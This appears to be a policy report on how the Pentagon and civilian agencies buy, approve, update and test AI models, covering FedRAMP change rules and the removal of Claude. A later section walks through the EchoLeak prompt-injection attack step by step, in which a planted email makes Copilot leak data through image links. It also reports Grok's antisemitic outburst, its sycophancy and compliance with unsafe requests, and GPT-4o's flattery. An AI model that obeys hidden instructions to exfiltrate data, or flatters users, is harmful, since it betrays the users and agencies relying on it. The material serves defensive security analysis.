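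The military services' written policies are better than their practice. GAO's *DOD Acquisition Reform* (2024) found that all three military departments had fully built repeated cycles of design, testing and delivery into their policies for the software pathway, but not into those for the other routes it examined. Officials from nine programs on various routes differed in how well they understood these cycles. Officials in one program regarded the whole system as the minimum viable product and had no plans to improve it. However, officials with experience of the software pathway reported more frequent and consistent input from senior leaders.

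These figures don't show whether the pathway delivers software faster, because GAO counted programs and examined policies but did not compare delivery times for similar software on different routes. Programs send the Pentagon performance data twice a year, and those data could support such a comparison.

### What 13 AI purchases showed

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including four purchases at the Defense Department, and reviewed 44 contracts and agreements. GAO chose the purchases for variety, so the results do not represent all federal AI buying. Because it compared types of contract rather than acquisition pathways, the review is evidence about the problems the software acquisition pathway should solve, not about the pathway's success.

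Officials at every agency GAO interviewed thought traditional timelines were a poor match for AI. Leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs said that an ordinary contract can take two years to award, including up to a year for approvals. Officials on the Army's Project Linchpin, which builds shared AI infrastructure, objected to the usual pattern of five years of development followed by maintenance.

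Shortcuts taken to save time left two programs with less control over their vendors. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used an existing contract to meet its deadlines for a tool that helps communities plan for disasters. The contract limited the terms the agency could add, so it could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award. Maven, the Pentagon program that searches imagery for potential targets, began without well-defined requirements to move quickly. Its officials found they could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables, and are adding performance requirements to later contracts.

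Testing was difficult everywhere. NIST officials told GAO that no universal AI tests exist because the services differ so much. Two programs nevertheless found workable methods. Maven gave several vendors small contracts and tested their products before committing to larger contracts. It delivers new capabilities in 90-day cycles. GSA repeatedly runs competing models through the same tests for USAi, its chatbot platform for federal agencies, partly to find out whether a new version justifies a higher price.

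Price can also determine whether a program fields a model. The Army's XM30 combat vehicle program, one of the three weapon programs on the software pathway, received AI licensing proposals of around $300,000 per vehicle per year. The licenses would have cost more than $500 million annually, and the Army refused.

Officials at all four agencies told GAO they had to work out how to buy AI on their own. None of the agencies systematically recorded lessons from its AI purchases, because their policies did not require it. All four agreed to change this.

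### Yearly releases and a model the program does not own

OpenAI released GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra between December 2025 and September 2026, an average of one every two to three months. A program that delivers once a year would skip most of them. Yearly delivery is only the minimum, and the department encourages faster delivery where practical. Maven's 90-day cycles would nearly match OpenAI's pace. The pathway allows a program to keep up with new models but doesn't require it to. The Pentagon aims to field new models within 30 days, about a twelfth of the time the pathway allows between deliveries.

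Ownership is the harder problem. The department created the pathway for custom software, which a ready-made chatbot is not. According to Lugo and Davis, the Pentagon has bought generative AI for general use, such as the tools on GenAI.mil, mainly through licenses and platform contracts. The convoy tool belongs on the pathway because the command pays a company to write it, but the model inside it is still a service. GAO found that most of the AI contracts it reviewed were also for services.

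Several of the pathway's rules are based on the assumption that the government has access to the software's internals. Programs must negotiate, as far as practicable, for source code, build procedures and test results, so that another contractor can take over the work. A commercial developer is unlikely to hand over its model's weights, let alone its training process. The command can protect itself by keeping the connection between tool and model simple enough that it can switch to a competitor's model, which fits the department's preference for open interfaces.

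With most purchased software, a team can add a supplier's update to its backlog and install it when convenient. A model provider can remove that choice by retiring the old version, as Microsoft planned to do with the November 2024 version of GPT-4o on Azure Government, and the retirement date then becomes a deadline for the program. O'Hearn and Smith advise buyers to ask vendors how and when they will update a model, and a program manager should have the answer before setting the release schedule. They also tell buyers to disregard any system described as a black box. That advice is harder to follow with frontier models, because even their developers cannot fully explain how the models reach an answer.

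Value assessments suit a rented model well because users can judge its results without knowing how it works. In January 2023, for example, the Department of Veterans Affairs retired an AI tool for detecting suicide risk because its improvement over existing tools did not justify the cost. The convoy planners could run the same requests through GPT-5.4 and Terra and choose the cheaper model if the plans were equally good. They could repeat this every quarter, but the authorizing official would still have to accept each change of model behind the tool.

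## Approving a model update or replacement

When a provider changes the model behind an approved service, it decides what kind of change it is making and whom to notify, and the agency decides whether its own authorization still covers the changed service. In 2026 FedRAMP rewrote the rules for providers, who now notify their customers of a significant change instead of needing the government's permission.

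According to FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026), the old requirement was one of the largest incentives for companies to build separate government versions of their products. The FedRAMP Board voted to support the new process across the government, and FedRAMP staff began preparing guides for agencies. The agency's role is largely unchanged, and the official who signed the ATO still answers for the risk, even if a notice arrives after the model has changed.

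### How a provider classifies a change

Under FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), a provider planning a significant change first checks whether it would move the service to a different certification class, which requires a new assessment. If not, the provider checks whether the change is routine, and then whether it is transformative. Any other significant change is adaptive, and FedRAMP expects most changes that do not happen regularly to be in this category.

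| Category | Main tests | Example | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification class change | The whole service moves to another class | Moving from Class C to Class D | Undergo a new assessment |
| Routine recurring | Staff do it as part of normal duties; nothing breaks; no executive has to approve it | Adding servers; swapping a faulty part for a better version of the same thing | Keep a record; no notice |
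| Adaptive | Security plans need minimal changes; existing functions need checking afterward | Adding models to an approved AI service without exposing federal customer data to new services | Notify customers within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | The service's risk or the customers' duties change; the work needs its own design, budget and testing | Adding an AI capability that affects federal customer data in a different way, such as training on it | Notify customers 30 business days before starting and again 10 business days before; report within 5 business days after finishing and after verification |

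For the chatbot that summarizes uploaded documents, a new model on the same cloud service would be an adaptive change. If the provider also connected the service to another company's search engine that received the staff's questions, the change would be transformative. FedRAMP gives integrating a new third-party service as an example of a transformative change. For such a change, the provider should bring in an outside assessor before starting if any of the security decisions need human judgment.

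Thirty business days is at least six calendar weeks, which is longer than the 30 days in which the Pentagon aims to field a new model. A developer can shorten the delay for users by giving notice before the commercial release, because the wait starts with the first notice. A cloud company that hosts another developer's product may learn of a new feature too late to give early notice. An adaptive change has no waiting period, so FedRAMP's notice rules alone would not stop the Pentagon from meeting its target for a plain model update.

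The AI example under adaptive changes covers adding a model but does not mention replacing the model behind an unchanged product name. The adaptive category fits such a replacement better than the routine category, because it calls for a check of existing functions after the change. A routine change must not break anything, and a new model can break an application whose developers wrote its instructions for the old one. A provider might still call the replacement routine because it releases improvements regularly, and customers would then get no formal notice.

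The provider itself decides how to classify each change. FedRAMP's draft guidance from May 2025 called the provider "solely responsible" for this decision and did not require it to consult an assessor about a change it considered adaptive. The final rules are clearer about AI than the draft, which contained no AI examples. FedRAMP can demand the provider's records of how it classified each change, but customers do not receive them by default. An agency that wants notice of every model change should require it in its contract.

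### Notices and binding dates

An adaptive notice must explain the category the provider chose, the reason for the change and the effect on customers. It also includes the provider's analysis of the business or security impact, its plan for verifying the affected controls and the name of the person who approved the change. Providers must publish notices in both human-readable form and JSON, and keep a year's notices available. FedRAMP does not require a comparison of the model's answers before and after the change, though a provider may include one. An agency can try to obtain one through its contract. FedRAMP's limits on agency demands concern security material, so they probably don't cover a request for accuracy results.

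In an emergency, a provider may make even a transformative change before sending the notices. A provider under a corrective action plan may have to wait longer than usual or get FedRAMP's approval in advance.

The rules cover Classes B, C and D, and providers have been able to adopt them since July 4, 2026. They become binding on different dates for the two types of certification.

| Certification | Binding on new certifications | Binding on existing certifications | Grace period ends |
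|---|---|---|---|
| 20x | July 4, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | At the first independent assessment that starts after January 1, 2027 |
| Rev5 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 | June 1, 2027 |

FedRAMP wanted most Rev5 providers to adopt the notification process by the end of 2026. Until June 2027, an agency may therefore deal with one cloud company that asks permission before adding a model and another that reports the addition two weeks later. The agency needs an internal procedure that works for both.

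### Why the test follows the data

FedRAMP has a good reason to classify a model update by what happens to the data, even though the update mainly changes the model's behavior. It certifies a service once for many agencies, and data takes largely the same path through the service for all of them. Error rates, however, depend on the task. The same update might improve one agency's contract summaries and worsen another's medical record summaries, and the provider usually cannot see either agency's results.

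This division of labor works if each agency tests the model on its own tasks, but the rules do not require this. Agencies can easily mistake a provider's "adaptive" label for a finding that nothing important has changed. Because the provider has 10 business days after finishing a change to send the notice, staff could also use the new model for two weeks before the authorizing official hears about it.

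A change in a model's behavior can also put data at risk. If an agency's chatbot can send email and the new model is more likely than the old one to obey an instruction hidden in an uploaded document, the update raises the chance that a document leaves the agency. This is true although the data flows on the provider's diagram stay the same. An official could reasonably treat that update as significant for the agency's own system even though the provider called it adaptive. That judgment would depend on the chatbot's permission to send email, which only the agency knows about.

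### Approval by platform or by model

New models on Google's Vertex AI inherit the platform's approval, while Amazon lists approvals in GovCloud model by model. Platform approval is faster because there is no queue for each model. It also fits FedRAMP's adaptive category, since the data stay inside a boundary that assessors have already examined. But staff can begin using a model before anyone at the agency has tested it. Anthropic announces new models through its account contacts and release notes. An administrator can choose the default model for new conversations, but users can still pick another. Administrators can also assign different seat types to groups of users, so an agency could try an Opus model with a few people first. This would not work for a new Sonnet model, because every seat type includes it.

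Approving each model separately gives someone the chance to reject it. This is useful only if reviewers check something that differs between models, such as who supplied the weights or how the serving software loads them. If they only repeat tests of the same servers and logins, the customer waits without learning anything about the new model. Part of Amazon's batch approval in June 2026 may have been this kind of repetition.

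An agency can combine the two designs by accepting the platform's approval for infrastructure security and keeping its own short list of models that its applications may call. The agency's testers can then use a new model on the first day, and everyone else can use it once the agency adds it to the list.

A provider handling the Defense Department's sensitive data at IL4 or above also needs DISA's provisional authorization, so a FedRAMP notice does not show that a new model may process CUI. These authorizations differ in scope. Amazon's June approval at IL4 and IL5 named particular model families, while Microsoft's IL6 approval covered its Azure OpenAI service, to which the company added GPT-5.2 eleven months later. A program manager should ask the provider whether DISA's authorization covers the service or only certain models, and get the answer in writing. The program's authorizing official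 must also decide whether the change is significant for the system, unless the system has a cATO that covers such releases.

### Testing an update on the agency's own work

The agency's own test starts before any update arrives, when the developers *pin* the model by setting the application to call one exact version instead of a general name that the provider can redirect to a newer version. Without a pin, the agency cannot choose when to change versions, and it may not be able to tell afterward which version wrote a given summary.

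The developers then build a fixed set of tasks from real work. For the chatbot, this could be several hundred documents, in the same mix that staff upload, each with a list of facts that a correct summary must contain. When a new version arrives, they run the set through both versions and give the summaries to reviewers who do not know which version wrote them. Running the set automatically requires a programming interface. According to an official quoted in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), GenAI.mil did not offer one in September 2026, so its users would have had to paste in each document by hand.

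The size of the set determines what the test can detect. Suppose the current model makes a serious mistake in 2 percent of summaries, and the agency wants to know if the new one makes them in 4 percent. The usual formula for comparing two rates gives the number of documents, *n*, that each model must summarize:

*n* = [*a*√(2*p*(1 − *p*)) + *b*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

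Here *p*₁ is 0.02, *p*₂ is 0.04 and *p* is their average, 0.03. The constant *a* is 1.645, which limits false alarms to 5 percent, and *b* is 0.842, which gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise. The expression in square brackets is about 0.6, and squaring it and dividing by 0.0004 gives 899 documents. The number of documents needed changes sharply with the size of the rise that matters to the agency.

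| Rise in the error rate | Chance of detecting it | Documents for each model |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 10% | 80% | About 110 |
| 2% to 4% | 80% | About 900 |
| 2% to 4% | 90% | About 1,250 |
| 2% to 3% | 80% | About 3,000 |

Small trials are misleading. With 100 documents, the old model would make about two mistakes and a model twice as bad would make about four. In roughly one trial in four, the worse model would, by chance, make no more mistakes than the old one. A team that tries a new version on a few dozen documents and likes the results has learned little more than that the new version is not a disaster.

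Testing both models on the same documents can reduce the work, because the comparison then depends only on the documents where the two models differ. If the new model repeats half of the old one's mistakes, about 620 documents are enough. The overlap in mistakes isn't known in advance, so preparing 900 is safer.

Before it sees the results, the agency should decide how many extra mistakes would disqualify the new version. The old model should make about 18 mistakes on 900 documents, and the agency could reject the new version if it makes at least 12 more than the old one. This rule would reject a model with twice the old error rate about four times in five, and an equally good model about 3 percent of the time. If the agency sets the threshold afterward, a team that has waited months for a better model may find reasons to excuse 12 extra mistakes.

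Grading takes the most time. If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each summary, 1,800 summaries take 300 hours, or about eight working days for five people. For later updates, the agency can halve the work by reusing the old model's graded summaries, though reviewers' standards may drift over time. A second AI model could do the first round of grading, with people checking a sample of its judgments. This would save time, but the second model's mistakes would affect the results. This effort may not be justified for a chatbot that only summarizes press releases, and 110 documents would be enough to catch a severe drop in performance.

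Even a test of 900 documents can miss rare failures. A mistake that occurs once in 1,000 summaries has about a 40 percent chance of never appearing. An average can also hide a decline in one type of work. If 150 of the 900 documents are contracts, doubling the error rate on contracts would add about three mistakes, too few to distinguish from chance. If contracts matter most, they need a larger test set of their own.

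For these reasons the agency should release the new version to a small group before everyone gets it. If 100 of the chatbot's 2,000 users each make five summaries per working day for two weeks, they will produce 5,000 summaries, and a one-in-1,000 failure should occur about five times. To catch such failures, the agency should make reporting easy, have reviewers check a random sample, and tell the group that the model has changed so that they know to look for new kinds of mistakes.

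The old version must stay ready throughout the overlap period. Developers should be able to restore it by changing one setting, and the agency should decide in advance who may do so without asking permission. The authorizing official can approve both versions for that period, because otherwise returning to the old version might count as another change that needs a decision.

The procedure takes about 18 working days, with eight for grading and ten for the small group. That fits within the Pentagon's 30 days and leaves a little time for the official's decision, if the task set already exists and the team can test while any security approval is pending. Building the set for the first time could take longer than testing with it.

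### When the vendor retires the old version

When a provider retires the pinned version, the agency can no longer choose when to switch, and it cannot return to the old model if the new one fails. It therefore needs to finish its small release while both models still run. For the version of GPT-4o that Microsoft planned to retire on October 1, 2026, the 18 working days of testing would have had to start by early September, or a month earlier if the agency wanted some weeks of overlap after the full release. The developers also need to save the old model's answers to the task set before it is retired, because they cannot generate them later.

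The approval threshold also has to change when an update is forced. An agency can reject an optional update that performs worse than its current model and keep what it has. In a forced update, it will lose the old model regardless of the test results, so it has to decide how many mistakes the work can tolerate and whether staff would do better with no tool than with the new one. If the replacement makes mistakes in 4 percent of summaries, for example, the agency might accept it for internal notes but not for contracts.

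Vendors retire models on a schedule that customers can plan for. The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026 began with a political dispute and forced users to replace the model with far less warning.

### The removal of Claude from Pentagon networks

Anthropic became the first AI company to clear the Pentagon's security requirements for classified work in late 2024, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. For more than a year, its model Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be running on the department's classified networks. Claude mostly summarized information there and had no connection to weapons. It was also part of the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir supplies to the Pentagon.

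In January 2026, Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on use. On February 27, President Trump told agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced a six-month period for handing over its work to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion, reports that Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk on March 3. On March 6, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, which set a deadline of September 2.

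A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple. But the replacement still had to pass security reviews before it could run on a classified network, and engineers had to rework each tool they had built around Claude. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies how people rely on machines, called software changes in the department "excruciating". She also worried that users, who had learned where Claude tended to go wrong, would keep checking for those mistakes while the new model made different ones. Her concern is a strong argument for telling users about a change and monitoring the first weeks closely.

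By June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The department missed its 180-day deadline by a few weeks. On September 10, eight days after the deadline, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told reporters that about 90 percent of the work had moved. He said that Maven had switched "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, as Vincent reported. In early October Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a reprint of a BBC report, confirmed that the department had stopped using Claude.

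The courts did not stop the removal. On August 27, six days before the deadline, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. She struck down Trump's government-wide ban, Hegseth's order barring military contractors from doing business with the company, and one of the two risk designations. But she did not require the Pentagon to keep Claude, and wrote that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). The second designation, under a different law, remained in force, as Michael pointed out in FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026).

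On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that second designation by two votes to one. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly restricted model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. Testing each version of a model on the same set of lawful military tasks would measure part of that risk, by showing how often the model refuses and whether the next version refuses more, but no test can show whether a company will withdraw its service in a dispute. On October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted in November that the full court would probably grant it.

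While the Pentagon was finishing the removal, Anthropic extended its $1-per-user offer to federal agencies through October 31 (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*). Civilian agencies could therefore still buy at a discount from a supplier the Pentagon had prohibited as a risk, which shows that the designation depended little on a general security assessment of the model.

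Officials and contractors describe the replacement as a success. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said it had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found Grok much faster. Both men have an interest in calling the replacement a success, since Michael led the negotiations that failed and Palantir sells the ability to switch models. Neither offered error rates from before and after the change. Users can easily judge speed, but preferring one model's answers does not show that those answers contain fewer mistakes. The claims may be true, but they would be much easier to believe with a record of the same intelligence tasks run through Claude and its successors.

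Michael concluded that the Pentagon should never have relied on one model, whatever company made it. The department now uses models from several companies, and people who build applications on Maven choose among them. This makes the next forced replacement easier, because an approved alternative is already running, but it adds testing for each model. If an office used four models, each with a new version every quarter, and graded 900 summaries for each version, the grading alone would take 2,400 hours a year, more than one full-time job. Most offices will have to test fewer models, or only those that do their most important work.

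## What the security review catches and what it misses

Agencies accept a delay because they expect the review to make a service safer. Whether it does depends on the source of the risk. Data can leak through a weakness in the system that hosts the model, or an attacker can manipulate the application built around the model to extract data. The model itself can also produce false or flattering answers, or take reckless actions when it controls other software.

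### Weaknesses in the hosting system

The best evidence would be a comparison of how often attackers breach authorized and unauthorized systems. Nobody appears to have published one, and it would be hard to interpret because authorized systems tend to hold more sensitive data and attract more capable attackers. The remaining evidence is known failures and audits, which show whether officials did the work a review requires.

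The Defense Department inspector general's *Audit of the DoD's Compliance with Security Requirements* (2023) examined five military systems that ran on commercial clouds. All the clouds had FedRAMP and Defense Department approval at the right impact level. But the five authorizing officials had not read all the required documents on the clouds' remaining risks, such as the outside assessors' reports and the providers' lists of unfixed weaknesses. All five believed that the earlier approvals had dealt with the risk.

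GSA told ProPublica, which published Dudley and Burke's investigation of Microsoft's cloud, that FedRAMP's job is to give agencies the information they need to decide for themselves whether a service is secure enough. FedRAMP does not make that decision. If an authorizing official assumes that it has, nobody makes the judgment that the ATO is supposed to record.

Civilian agencies have similar gaps after approval. GAO's *Selected Agencies Need to Better Protect Cloud Data* (2026) found that four agencies had fully carried out continuous monitoring for only three of the eight cloud systems it examined. Most had a monitoring plan, but staff did not always review the reports their providers sent. The four agencies do not represent the whole government, though GAO had found shortcomings at four others in 2023. Some systems never complete authorization. In 2023 the Energy Department's inspector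 general found two locations running cloud systems without the appropriate approvals and three where authorization was incomplete, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department watchdog finds agency cloud IT systems lacked appropriate authorizations*.

A long review can also find a problem without preventing it. FedRAMP's staff spent 480 hours and held 18 technical sessions reviewing GCC High, the Microsoft cloud whose encryption the company could not fully explain, before ending the review in October 2023. A new team restarted it in 2024 and examined only two of the product's many services, Exchange Online and Teams, before it too lost confidence. But agencies could use GCC High during the review, and by late 2024 a refusal would have disrupted those that relied on it. FedRAMP approved the product with a warning about unknown risks. Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation and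 has met the conditions of the approval.

In 2023, Chinese state hackers broke into GCC, a Microsoft government cloud that FedRAMP had already authorized, and stole emails from the commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China.

The review should also catch foreign access, since the Defense Department requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents. In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain the department's systems. Americans with security clearances, known as "digital escorts", supervised the engineers but often lacked the skill to judge their work. According to ProPublica, the arrangement began about a decade earlier, and Pentagon officials under three presidents did not notice it.

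Microsoft maintains that it disclosed the escorts in its security plan. ProPublica obtained the 125-page plan Microsoft submitted to DISA in February 2025. Two-thirds of the way through, it explains that screened staff escort unscreened staff, but it does not mention that some of the unscreened staff were foreigners working abroad. DISA reviewed and accepted the plan. John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the department, described the episode as a failure to ask the vendor exactly the right question.

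A reviewer who compares such a plan with a list of controls can confirm that an escort procedure exists. To find out who was being escorted, the reviewer would probably have had to read the access logs or talk to an escort. The reporting revealed an opening for espionage but no known theft. In September 2025 the department banned vendors from using China-based staff on its systems and required them to keep a digital record of maintenance by foreign engineers, according to ProPublica.

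Vendors also hire and pay the outside assessors, which a former GSA official compared to a restaurant paying its own health inspector. A former FedRAMP reviewer told ProPublica that Coalfire and Kratos, which Microsoft had hired to assess GCC High, privately admitted they could not get the information they needed. Kratos still recommended the product. It denies that it would approve anything it could not fully vet, and GSA sees no inherent conflict of interest in vendors paying their assessors.

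These cases give a lopsided picture, because a prevented break-in leaves nothing to report. Reviews do find weaknesses. One GCC High reviewer told the Justice Department that the team had found a problem whenever it managed to see inside a "black box". FedRAMP staff said Amazon and Google routinely supplied the kind of detail that Microsoft did not.

Consumer AI services also have failures that a government environment should prevent. In 2025 hundreds of thousands of private conversations with Grok turned up on Google, as Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) reminded Hegseth in a letter. ChatGPT Mil will keep data inside its own environment and not use it for training, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The authorized service is much safer for staff who would otherwise paste personnel files into a public chatbot.

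The safeguards provide that protection, however long the review takes. The officials the auditors criticized had approvals but had not read all the risk documents or monitoring reports. Reading them takes far less time than getting an approval, which can take months.

### Attacks on the application: EchoLeak

In January 2025 researchers at the security company Aim Security found that they could steal an organization's data by sending an email to one of its employees. The target was Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using the employee's own messages and files. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024. The attack, which the researchers named EchoLeak, used prompt injection, a technique that hides instructions to a model in text the model reads as part of its work. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstructed the steps from public information:

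1. The attacker words the email as an ordinary request to a colleague, so Microsoft's filter for hidden instructions lets it through. The email also asks the reader not to mention it.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents, follows the attacker's instructions, and writes confidential information into the web address of an image in its answer.
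3. Another filter removes outside links from Copilot's answers, but it misses a format that puts the address on a separate line.
4. The employee's software loads images automatically, which sends out the address and the secret in it. A browser rule blocks unknown sites, so the attacker routes the request through a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list, and Teams passes the secret on.

The employee never has to click on anything. Microsoft deployed a fix in May 2025, and the flaw became public on June 11. The company said it had no evidence that anyone had used the attack against its customers.

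The standard NIST catalog covers every step of the attack, which Reddy and Gujral match to controls on checking input, limiting privileges, restricting the flow of information, protecting the network boundary and keeping audit records. But Microsoft already had safeguards at several of these points. An assessor who tried an obviously malicious email, an ordinary link and an image from an unknown site would have seen Copilot block all three. The flaw came from a chain of exceptions, one in each safeguard. A penetration test could have found it, but only if the testers knew prompt injection well and treated the model as part of the target.

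The control on limiting privileges comes closest to preventing the attack. Copilot could read only what the employee could read, so an ordinary permissions check would have found nothing wrong. A stricter interpretation of the control would stop Copilot from using strangers' emails to answer questions about internal projects. Reddy and Gujral point out that EchoLeak would then fail by design, though users would lose some useful answers. They did not reproduce the attack or test any defenses, so their assessment of what would have stopped it is theoretical.

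A reviewer can recognize this kind of risk without finding the particular exploit. In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, the software developer Simon Willison attributes such leaks to a combination of private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out, and says he has seen similar attacks on a dozen products. Removing any one of the three stops the leak. A chatbot that summarizes uploaded documents needs the private data and often has to read outsiders' text, so the agency's best option is to block the way out. It can stop the chatbot from loading outside images or links, and should also check what each approved address can fetch on someone else's behalf.

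Similar flaws have appeared since. In June 2026 the security firm Varonis disclosed an attack on Copilot's enterprise search that needed a single click. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes how the attack combined an AI-specific weakness with two classic web bugs of the kind conventional testers look for. According to The Next Web, phishing filters were unlikely to flag the malicious link because it led to a genuine microsoft.com address.

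Another Copilot fault required no attacker. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (Underhill, 2026) reported that Copilot Chat had summarized emails labeled confidential even where the organization had set up data loss prevention (DLP) controls. TechInformed traced this to a coding error that let Copilot read items in the Sent and Drafts folders. An assessor could have caught the error by labeling a draft confidential and asking Copilot to summarize it. But Microsoft has not disclosed when the error entered the product, so a test before the initial approval might have been too early to find it. An agency would have to repeat the test after each update.

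### What IL5 accreditation certifies about Grok

Late on July 7, 2025, Elon Musk's AI company, then called xAI, updated the software behind Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. Grok began posting antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler", and the company disabled it after 16 hours. Less than 14 months later, the Pentagon made a government version of Grok available on GenAI.mil with IL5 accreditation.

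IL5 accreditation covers the hosting environment and the data, so it does not certify that Grok resists manipulation or that an episode like the one in July 2025 cannot recur. The Department of War described the product as built for "secure, consistent enterprise use" but did not mention any test of its behavior. When GenAI.mil opened with Gemini, the department cited IL5 as evidence of security and Gemini's connection to Google Search as the reason to trust its answers. Searching the web can reduce invented facts, but it does not measure accuracy. Hegseth's memo at the time told all personnel to work the tool into their routines immediately.

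Whether the government's Grok could fail as the public one did depends partly on the cause. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported the company's explanation that a code change had given Grok obsolete instructions on how to treat users' posts. Those instructions belonged to the application on X, so a government version with its own instructions would not have them. Five days after the update, Musk blamed the model itself. According to Maginative, he wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through Grok's instructions, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". That kind of fault is in the model's weights, so it would still be present in an accredited environment.

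The company has since released newer models, so neither explanation shows how the Pentagon's version behaves. According to SecureWorld (2026), it is unclear whether the military version differs meaningfully from the commercial one.

Government reviewers examined Grok's behavior outside the accreditation process. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026), a classified NSA review in November 2024 found security concerns in Grok that it did not find in other models, including Claude. A GSA team later reported that Grok tended to comply with unsafe requests when run without added safeguards. Futurism, summarizing the Journal's reporting, wrote that GSA also considered Grok too sycophantic and too easy to manipulate. Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, circulated memos about Grok's safety and then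 resigned, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought. Much of this comes from anonymous sources, and a GSA official told the Journal that the agency evaluates all frontier models rigorously.

Recent government testing also found Grok more susceptible than other models to data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from. Poisoning happens during training, so a poisoned model would pass the usual check for tampering after delivery.

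In her March 2026 letter, Warren asked Hegseth whether the department had carried out any test and evaluation of Grok, as it normally does for other purchases. The department's August announcement does not include this information. The department's testers may have done this work without publishing it, but IL5 accreditation is not evidence that they did.

Grok's weak restraints can be useful. Officials found it good at imitating an adversary, which helps in war games. The same quality could be harmful in a tool that advises soldiers on their benefits, but both uses have the same impact level if their data is equally sensitive.

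Other rules cover part of the gap. According to an article in Lawfare, federal policy requires agencies to reassess AI systems that pose a serious risk instead of relying on earlier approvals. But the Pentagon has reduced its capacity for such work by halving its operational testing office, as Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, pointed out. She argued that the commercial models the department was buying would probably fall short of the usual defense thresholds for critical uses. Developers have since replaced those models, so her conclusion may no longer hold.

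A security assessment can establish which systems a model can reach, but not whether it will stay within its instructions when a shortcut is available. This gap matters more when the model can act on its own. In 2026, several companies' models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests.

### Whether the public finds the faults first

Another argument for waiting, separate from the review, is that an agency can learn from the faults that millions of people find in the commercial model in the meantime. In April 2025, for example, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter users so heavily that OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. The table lists this and other serious faults that came to light in 2025 and 2026.

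| Fault | Release | Discovery | Days to discovery | Wait that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update flatters users | April 25, 2025 | By April 28, 2025 | 3 or fewer | 30 days |
| Grok update leads to antisemitic posts | July 7, 2025 | July 8, 2025 | Less than 1 | 30 days |
| EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot | November 2023 | January 2025; public in June 2025 | More than 400 | None of 30, 90 or 180 days |
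| Grok produces sexual images, including of children | Unclear | By January 8, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Copilot summarizes confidential emails | Not disclosed | January 21, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |
| SearchLeak in Copilot's enterprise search | Unclear | By June 4, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |

Among the cases with known dates, a one-week wait would have caught both faults in behavior, and waiting 30, 90 or 180 days would have caught nothing more. The EchoLeak figure counts from Copilot's commercial launch, though Microsoft may have introduced parts of the flaw later. Three dated cases are too few to estimate a general rate, and the table leaves out faults that nobody has found. But the pattern is plausible, because anyone can notice a chatbot that praises Hitler, whereas finding EchoLeak required skilled people to look for it.

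An agency that waited 180 days after GPT-4o's launch and then accepted updates automatically would still have received the flattering version on the day OpenAI released it, because the model was almost a year old by then. To benefit from the public's experience, an agency has to pin a version and wait again before each change. The Grok fault was probably irrelevant to government users. If the company's explanation is right, the faulty instructions existed only on X, so the Pentagon's version never had the problem and a wait would not have helped.

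Publicly reporting a flaw does not guarantee that it will be fixed. Warren's letter cites a February 2025 report that Grok had given advice on committing terrorist attacks. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that in November 2026 GAO obtained information that could help with such an attack from Grok and its three main competitors.

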